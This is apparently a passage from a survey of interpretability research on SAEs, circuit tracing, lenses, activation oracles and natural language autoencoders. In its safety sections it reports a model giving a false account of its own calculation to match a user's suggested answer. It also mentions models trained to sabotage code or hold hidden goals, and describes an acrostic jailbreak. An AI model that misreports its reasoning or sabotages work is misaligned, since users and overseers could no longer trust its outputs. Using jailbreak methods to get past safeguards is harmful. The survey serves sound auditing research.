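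SAEs can also help researchers compare models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes an SAE trained on representations of words in context, combined with the probabilities that language models gave those words. Its features therefore pick out kinds of text on which the models differ. For example, a 13-billion-parameter model handled archaic spellings in historical texts better than the 7-billion-parameter version.

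An unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work than in a detector, because researchers can check the hypothesis without it. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, they can label headlines for that topic directly and count the clicks. Researchers can use such checks to rule out false leads, but not to find concepts missing from the dictionary, and the experiments with different starting weights suggest that any one dictionary lacks many.

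Most of this evidence also concerns patterns in text. It shows that SAEs are useful for analysing data, including training data and model outputs, but not that they can find unexpected mechanisms inside a model. Evidence for finding such mechanisms comes mainly from circuit tracing, which uses related dictionaries, and from audits.

Simpler methods can also compete with SAEs at discovering patterns in data. The DeepMind team used an SAE to find that only the harmless examples in its own data contained questions, so a classifier could succeed by looking for question marks. The team removed this pattern before comparing methods, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find similar flaws, including a dataset in which AI-written text was more likely to end with a full stop. They then found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over millions of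 tokens and looking at where it responded most. An SAE that has already been trained and labelled still has a practical advantage, because it separates patterns that a single probe would combine.

Marks also sees a use for SAEs in removing a known but unwanted concept when no labelled data isolates it. Suppose a classifier learns professions from biographies in which all the nurses are women and all the professors are men. The data can't show whether the classifier relies on profession or gender, but a researcher can read the labels of its SAE features and remove the features that concern gender. Marks and colleagues did this successfully. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the example was easier than it had seemed. The method would be more valuable for a concept that no list of words captures, but Marks acknowledges that it is less certain to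 work there.

### SAEs at AI companies

Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised SAE research after its tests and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues still considered SAEs promising for investigating mysterious failures and did not recommend abandoning them. Later in 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of JumpReLU SAEs for its open Gemma 3 models. In October 2025, Anthropic published a short update on initialising dictionaries. Its circuits research has relied on transcoders.

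These releases show continued interest in feature dictionaries, but not which companies train SAEs on their frontier models in 2026. Companies have little need to publish such tools if they use them only for internal investigations. Barez and colleagues list the two Gemma Scope collections as the main open resources for models with more than ten billion parameters. Outside researchers therefore do most of their SAE work on models far less capable than the ones whose safety matters most.

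## Circuits and attribution graphs

A feature dictionary lists things a model may represent, but it doesn't show how the model computes one from another. Researchers study this by looking for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim carries out a particular behaviour. A circuit for refusal, for example, might help developers predict which prompts will get past a safeguard.

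### Finding a circuit by intervention

The best-known circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They used what has become the usual procedure.

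1. Choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and contrasting prompts that don't. The contrasting sentences here named three different people, so no name occurred twice.
2. Score each component by activation patching, to see how much it affects the choice between "Mary" and "John".
3. Keep the components with the largest effects and work out what each of them does.
4. Ablate everything else and check whether the remaining subgraph still produces the behaviour.

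Wang and colleagues kept 26 of the model's 144 attention heads in their circuit. In their account, some of these heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Others carry that information to the last token, where it steers a third group away from "John". This third group copies the remaining name, "Mary", into the output. The circuit also contains heads that make the right answer less likely and backup heads that take over when researchers disable the main copying heads.

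The full model's logit difference between the right name and the wrong one averaged 3.56, so it favoured the right name by about 35 to 1. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the difference was about 3.1, or 22 to 1, which is 87 per cent of the full model's difference. Wang and colleagues also ran stricter tests and reported that these revealed gaps in their explanation.

### Automating the search

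Wang and colleagues did most of this by hand. Conmy and colleagues (2023) automated the selection with an algorithm called ACDC, which works backwards from the output, one connection at a time. It replaces the value passing along each connection with the value from a contrasting prompt, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

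ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it considers, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with calculus:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a,

where a is a component's activation on one prompt, a′ is its activation on the contrasting prompt, and m is the score being explained. The derivative is the slope of the score with respect to the activation. Two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, the operation that computes slopes during training, are enough for every component.

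The estimate can be badly wrong when the slope changes between the two activations. Suppose the score is max(0, a − 1), and the activation is 0 on one prompt and 3 on the other. Swapping the activations changes the score by 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching gives an estimate of zero. A variant called integrated gradients uses the average slope between 0 and 3, which is ⅔, and gives the correct answer of 3 × ⅔ = 2, but it needs several backward passes instead of one. Because all these scores are estimates, researchers still have to test the finished circuit by ablation.

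### How firm the results are

A circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller and colleagues (2024) varied details that papers often treat as minor, such as whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to replace activations with averages or with activations from another prompt. The scores of published circuits changed considerably.

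The indirect-object circuit's score of 87 per cent depends partly on how Wang and colleagues tested it. They replaced the ablated activations with averages over sentences built on the same template. Those averages still contain the information that a name occurs at a certain position, so the circuit didn't have to compute it. Using zeros instead would have made its task harder.

Two circuits can also pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every possible subgraph. They found many different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and many different interpretations of a single circuit. The usual criteria didn't favour one over another. Researchers can't search a large language model exhaustively, so when they find one good circuit, they don't know how many others would have done as well.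 Any circuit that works is enough for switching a behaviour off, but predicting the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts requires the right one.

Mueller and colleagues built the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025) to compare methods under the same conditions. It covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, on models with up to eight billion parameters. One part scores how well a method's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour at many different sizes, so that the result doesn't depend on a convenient choice of size. Attribution methods and methods that use gradient descent to learn which connections to keep did best on this part. The other part tests whether a method can locate a particular intermediate variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. A method trained with labelled examples of the variable did best, and SAE features were no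 better than the raw activations. A shared task at a 2025 workshop reused the benchmark, and entrants improved on the circuit scores, partly by combining several methods.

Researchers can use these rankings to choose a search method. The rankings are less useful for judging whether people can understand the resulting circuits, since a circuit of unlabelled connections can get an excellent score.

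### Transcoders

A circuit of attention heads leaves out much of what happens in the MLPs, where each neuron may respond to several things. SAE features are easier to label, but tracing one SAE feature's effect on another through an MLP is hard, because the MLP's nonlinear function makes the strength of the connection different on every input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with transcoders. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it reads an MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. Its training loss is

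‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …),

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and each z is a feature's activation.

Each transcoder feature has a decoder direction, which it adds to the residual stream, and an encoder direction, which determines what activates it. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is

z × (decoder direction of the earlier feature · encoder direction of the later one).

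If the earlier feature has an activation of 2 and a decoder direction of (1, 0.5), and the later feature has an encoder direction of (0.8, 0.4), the contribution is 2 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 2. Because the two directions are fixed once training ends, only the activation depends on the prompt, and researchers can see which features are connected without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same method to calculate which tokens in the vocabulary would most directly activate one feature in GPT-2 small. The top results were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for surnames, mainly Polish ones.

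The researchers build a circuit by starting from a late feature, keeping the few earlier features that contribute most to it, and repeating the process for each of those. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. Transcoder features thus seem no less interpretable, although the raters were the researchers themselves and the sample was small.

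### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic extended this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) applies it. The researchers used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to all later ones. A feature that persists through ten layers then appears once in a diagram instead of ten times.

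Substituting transcoders for the MLPs gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. In a smaller test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To analyse a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's actual output and the transcoders' prediction. They also copy the attention patterns from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and every feature's effect on every other is a simple product like the one above.

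The attribution graph is a diagram of these effects. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers deleted nodes and connections that contributed little to the output. This typically removed about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then grouped features with similar meanings by hand. In the Dallas example, the finished graph has a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin".

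A graph can look more faithful than it is because its error terms guarantee an exact match with the original output. An error term can strongly influence the answer, in which case the graph shows only that something at that layer mattered. Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph also shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that token. In July 2025, Anthropic described a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add these explanations to the graphs.

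A transcoder can also predict an MLP's output correctly but compute it differently. If one input is very common in the training data, the transcoder may learn a feature that memorises the answer for that input, while the MLP computes it by a general rule. Anthropic published a toy model of this failure in the same month. The transcoder's error term could be zero, so the graph would not reveal the problem.

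For these reasons, the researchers test their graphs by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Such tests support the main steps in a graph, but usually not its hundreds of minor connections.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that the cases they published were successes. Anthropic reported that understanding a graph took a few hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Researchers must also train the transcoders first, which is too expensive for many outside groups working on large models.

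### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from learned features were not clearly better than circuits built from the model's own neurons, which makes the resources that learned features require harder to justify. They compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that test subject-verb agreement, such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like" and not "likes".

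They scored each circuit on faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the share of the model's logit difference that remains when only the circuit is left intact. Completeness, as they use the term, is the share that remains when only the circuit is ablated. A good circuit therefore scores near 1 on faithfulness and near 0 on completeness.

About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect scores on both measures, comparable to the results with SAE features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they counted the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons, and circuits made from these had to be about 100 times as large. Nothing in particular makes features align with those entries, but the network applies its nonlinear function separately to each entry of the MLP's middle layer, which encourages features to align with single neurons there. Switching from integrated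 gradients to a better attribution method closed most of the remaining gap.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example without training any transcoders. Their program selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Increasing or reversing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' labels. On most of 50 questions about capitals, altering a single neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

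This is good evidence that neurons should be a standard baseline for transcoders. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues never reported a version of their method with neurons in place of transcoder features. The result is weaker evidence that neurons would be as good for exploring an unfamiliar behaviour, because Arora and colleagues already knew from Anthropic's graph what groups to expect and chose the 23 neurons by hand. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

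### Training networks with fewer connections

Researchers can also make circuits smaller by changing how the network is trained. Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all the weights are zero. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for this is small enough to draw on a page with every connection included. An early MLP uses two neurons, one to detect that a token is a quotation mark and one to tell single marks from double. A later attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

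On a set of such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. That comparison is fairer than one between models of the same size, because sparse networks are less capable for their size. But the models were small, and the tasks were simple choices between two tokens. Gao and colleagues also tried linking a sparse network to an existing ordinary one to help explain it, and described those results as preliminary. For now the approach offers little to an auditor examining a model that someone else has already trained.

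### Are neurons already legible?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish the idea of polysemantic neurons, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that the field had misread its own evidence, that most neurons in modern language models can be understood directly, and that researchers don't need to untangle a network with an SAE before studying it.

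One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and it became a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and data the same. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but didn't combine unrelated things.

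For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate unit. About 90 per cent of these units had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. He attributes many apparently unrelated responses to neurons' ranges gradually widening during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single job.

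Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in November. They studied a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of its expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised its loss by 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the passages where the neuron didn't fire were random text, which makes the task fairly easy. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. The simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

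*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a critique from late November, examined how the sparsity result changes with model size. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9 per cent.

| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
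| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as model size increases. But the total number of neurons grows much faster than the share falls, so the number that matter on each token still rises. inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues had left some always-active neurons out of their count. Including them raises the share kept in the Qwen model from about 8 to 18 per cent.

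This is consistent with the claim that single neurons are legible, since 286,000 neurons could each have one clear function. But explaining a behaviour also requires explaining how those neurons combine, and Cammarata acknowledges that the importance of combinations is an open question. Nobody outside Goodfire has yet published a test of the 90 per cent figure, though inneratom-ai has announced one.

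Other researchers accept part of the argument. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where space is limited, but not in MLP neurons, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, neurons would be suitable units for studying MLPs, but reading the residual stream might still require a dictionary. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to models whose architectures are secret.

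The sharpest objections concern the essay's optimism. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far. Together with the results of Arora and colleagues, the Goodfire work makes a good case for trying neurons before training a dictionary, but it hasn't yet produced an explanation of a dangerous behaviour that other methods missed.

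### Safety-relevant behaviours with a tested circuit

Most of the circuits that researchers have tested thoroughly concern grammar, arithmetic or factual recall. The main safety-relevant examples come from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is now several generations old.

The attribution graphs for refusal show features for particular dangers, such as mixing bleach with ammonia, activating a more general feature for harmful requests, which in turn promotes a refusal. In one jailbreak, the prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. The graph suggests that the model began to answer because it assembled the letters without representing the word they spelled. It refused only after finishing a sentence. This explains one failure in detail, but nobody has shown that such graphs predict which new jailbreaks will succeed.

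The same work suggests why the model sometimes invents answers. Features that promote "I don't know" answers are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers activated the "familiar" features for a made-up person called Michael Batkin, Claude answered that he played chess. This intervention makes the explanation one of the better-supported ones, but it covers only questions about people and things that may or may not be familiar to the model.

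Another graph showed the model giving a false account of its reasoning. A user asked for help with a calculation involving the cosine of a large number and suggested that the answer was 4. Claude couldn't compute the cosine. It worked backwards from the user's answer to a value that would produce it, and presented that value as the result of a calculation. Someone reading only the written steps would have had to check the arithmetic to notice. Lindsey and colleagues also traced a hidden goal in a version of the model they had trained to have one.

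None of these cases involves a model that deceives someone or sabotages work over a long task. Scale is part of the difficulty, because an attribution graph usually explains the choice of a single token. Even at one hour per graph, explaining a 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 hours. Arora and colleagues have since built a program that automatically groups and describes the parts of a graph, which could reduce the reading time. Researchers would still have to decide which tokens to examine and test each explanation on the model.

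## Describing activations in words

Another group of methods turns activations directly into words, with output ranging from a ranked list of single tokens to several paragraphs of text. These methods are easier to use than circuits or feature dictionaries, but they can produce fluent descriptions that are wrong.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A transformer uses a matrix to turn its final residual stream into token scores. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the same matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This works fairly well in late layers, where representations are close to their final form. It often fails in earlier layers, because the same direction can represent different things at different depths.

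Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaging these effects over tokens and a thousand prompts gives a matrix J for each layer:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer).

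Leaving out a normalisation step, the logit lens computes Wh and the Jacobian lens computes WJh.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and that in the last layer (1, 0) represents "the" and (0, 1) represents "spider". For a middle-layer activation of (2, 0), the logit lens gives "the" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0. But if adding (1, 0) to the middle-layer activation changes the last-layer activation by (0.2, 0.9) on average, then Jh is (0.4, 1.8), and the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first.

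A high score means the activation tends to make the model produce the word at some point, not necessarily next. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" as an example. Claude answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" at a middle layer, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

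Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of activations that combine a small number of these directions, typically up to 25. They argue that it works like the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, a small shared store that many brain processes read from and write to.

The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance, but it had a large effect on the model's output. The researchers split their concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then used each part to swap one concept for another. With both parts scaled to the same size, the inside part put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part. This result is partly a consequence of the method, because the researchers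 chose the J-space directions for their effect on the model's words.

Other experiments are more informative. When the researchers removed the most active J-space contents at every token, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage changed which language Claude named, but it still continued the passage in Spanish, evidently using information about the language that the swap didn't change.

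In an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several close similarities to the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences and note that a transformer lacks the brain's recurrent loops and clearly separate processors.

For safety work, it matters more whether people can interpret the word lists correctly. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in a model trained to sabotage code, and nothing similar in an unmodified model. But "fake" also appeared when Claude read a staged safety test, where it seemed to reflect suspicion about the scenario, so people can't tell from the list alone what is fake. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

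### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the vector h at its placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

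h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

Training requires questions with known answers. Some examples come from chats in which a system prompt set the model's behavior, such as talking like a pirate, so the researchers know the right answer to a question about the model's tone. Others are yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, a task that needs no labels. Training on about a million examples took only 10 GPU-hours for a model with eight billion parameters.

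Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on models that had been modified to hold secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. Across four such tasks, the best oracles did at least as well as every earlier white-box method, and on three they did at least as well as any other method. The prompts did not contain the secrets, and the oracles had not trained on activations from the modified models.

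Oracles are less reliable in other settings. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* that answers were often too vague to check, and that oracles gave confident but fabricated details when prompted to be more specific. Many apparent successes came from what they call text inversion, in which the oracle infers the text near the activation and answers from that, so an investigator could have learned as much by reading the text.

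An oracle can also guess from the question. If an investigator asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle can elaborate on that suggestion whatever the activation contains. In one test, an oracle had to explain a model's answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, and it invented a story about memorable brand names. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence barely predicts whether its answer is right. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that activations can contain a concept the oracle is unable to put into words.

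Better training and sampling help with some of these problems. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) split a model's written reasoning in two and had another model write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. Training on these questions made the oracle's answers more specific. Together with other changes, this training raised the score on the researchers' own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

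They also asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Only 19.4 per cent of cases passed this filter, but the accepted answers were right 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 46.6 per cent without the filter.

Some of the poor results were due to scoring. On a test for flattery, an oracle that nearly always answered "No" was 50 per cent accurate. When Bauer and colleagues scored it on the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of its answers, its AUROC was 0.83. But even after extra training on narrow tasks like this, oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning.

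There is little evidence so far that oracles improve a complete investigation. *AuditBench* (2026) gave AI agents different tools for finding hidden behaviours in 56 models. The best tools overall only prompted the models, using an auxiliary model to generate varied prompts. The oracle's raw output was too long and noisy for the agents, so the researchers filtered it in several stages. According to Anthropic, white-box tools helped mainly on the easier models, and agents often failed to turn accurate evidence into a correct hypothesis.

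### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for both questions and known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser, V, turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor, R, tries to recover the activation from that text alone:

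z = V(h), ĥ = R(z), loss = ‖h − ĥ‖².

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a final linear step converts its output into ĥ.

The researchers report reconstruction quality as the share of variance explained. They divide the average loss by the activations' average squared distance from their mean, then subtract the result from 1. If the average loss is 0.24 and the average squared distance is 0.8, the NLA explains 1 − 0.24/0.8, or 70 per cent of the variance. Guessing the mean activation every time would score zero.

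An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore give both models a warm start. They cut passages off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. They ask Claude to imagine which four or five features of the text a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After the warm start alone, the reconstructions typically explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations.

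The next stage is reinforcement learning. Ordinary gradient descent can't pass from the reconstructor back to the verbaliser, because the text between them consists of whole words that can't change by tiny amounts. The verbaliser has to learn by trial and error instead:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into an activation, and the researchers measure the errors.
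3. Training makes descriptions with below-average errors more likely and the others less likely. If four descriptions have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, it favours the first and discourages the last.
4. The reconstructor takes an ordinary training step towards predicting the right activation from these descriptions.

Another penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from its earlier writing style. By the end of training, the NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the figure from 38 to 71 per cent took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

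The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. The warm start prevents this, but the descriptions then begin as Claude's guesses about what a language model would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Checking the descriptions

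Reinforcement learning could improve the reconstructor's ability to decode the text without making the descriptions more useful to people. To check whether the descriptions improved too, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they knew some of the information that an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for NLAs on all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show progress during training but don't show that NLAs are better than simpler methods.

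The verbaliser might also encode information in details that people would overlook, such as word choice or the order of points. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow with training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences worsened it more, as expected, since shortening removes information.

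False statements are a bigger problem. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check claims in the descriptions against the original text, and found that the NLAs made false claims at a substantial rate. That rate stayed roughly flat through training, while the quality of the writing declined.

An NLA's claims about themes were true more often than its claims about names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one NLA got the general subject right but wrongly said that the text named a particular chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. All of these checks concern claims about the input, and rereading the prompt can't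 verify a claim about what the model is thinking.

Editing a description gives a more direct test. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude had written the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two resulting activations to Claude's activation at the line break.

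The edit worked about half the time: Claude ended the line in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The description therefore captured something that affected the rhyme, but adding a vector derived from "mouse" might simply make that word more likely.

In another experiment, a system prompt offered Claude a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of Claude's activations and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions, which made odd answers much more common. Neither edited word was a possible answer, so this is better evidence that the description reflected something Claude used to choose the number. However, the setting was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original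 behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

### Reconstruction and truth

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "medical text" for every legal document and "legal text" for every medical one. The reconstructor could learn the swap and recover the activations perfectly. Paraphrasing or translating the descriptions would not expose the error, because the false meaning would survive. The warm start makes a complete swap unlikely, but smaller errors could persist wherever the reconstructor can compensate for them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately instead of giving the whole description one score.

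In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) criticise training the reconstructor to give a single answer. In a one-dimensional example, one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally well, while another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. In both cases the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the two descriptions get the same loss even though they fit different activations. Lek and colleagues instead reward the verbaliser according to the whole range of activations that fit its description. On three families of open models, this kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of false claims and writing defects.

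More training doesn't necessarily make an NLA better for audits. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model, and catch a fabrication the model did not admit. Every score improved early in training, but longer training could make some of them worse. A developer who trains until reconstruction stops improving may therefore end up with a worse auditing tool than an earlier version. Giving the NLA activations from several layers and tokens, along with other changes, improved results and reduced false claims.

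### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A describer is a language model, so its descriptions may reflect what it learned in training instead of what the target model represents. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two earlier kinds of describer. One is a copy of the target model, with no further training, that receives an activation in its prompt. The other, like an activation oracle, is trained on questions with known answers.

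Li and colleagues began with questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained describer answered 64 per cent correctly from activations. The ordinary model did as well when it was given only the text and the question. Li and colleagues also reconstructed the input text from the activations, and answering from the reconstruction worked as well as the describer on most tasks. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that a describer reveals anything beyond the input.

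They then taught target models facts about fictional people that the describers had never seen. In one version, each person's attributes fitted stereotypes about the name. In a second, the researchers shuffled the attributes, and in a third they invented both the people and the attributes. The table shows how often each method gave the person's country correctly.

| Method | Attributes that fit the name | Shuffled attributes | Invented attributes |
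|---|---|---|---|
| Model that sees only the text | 36% | 2% | 0% |
| Untrained describer | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| Trained describer | 72% | 3% | 0% |

The trained describer did well only when it could guess the country from the name. When it read activations from a model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones.

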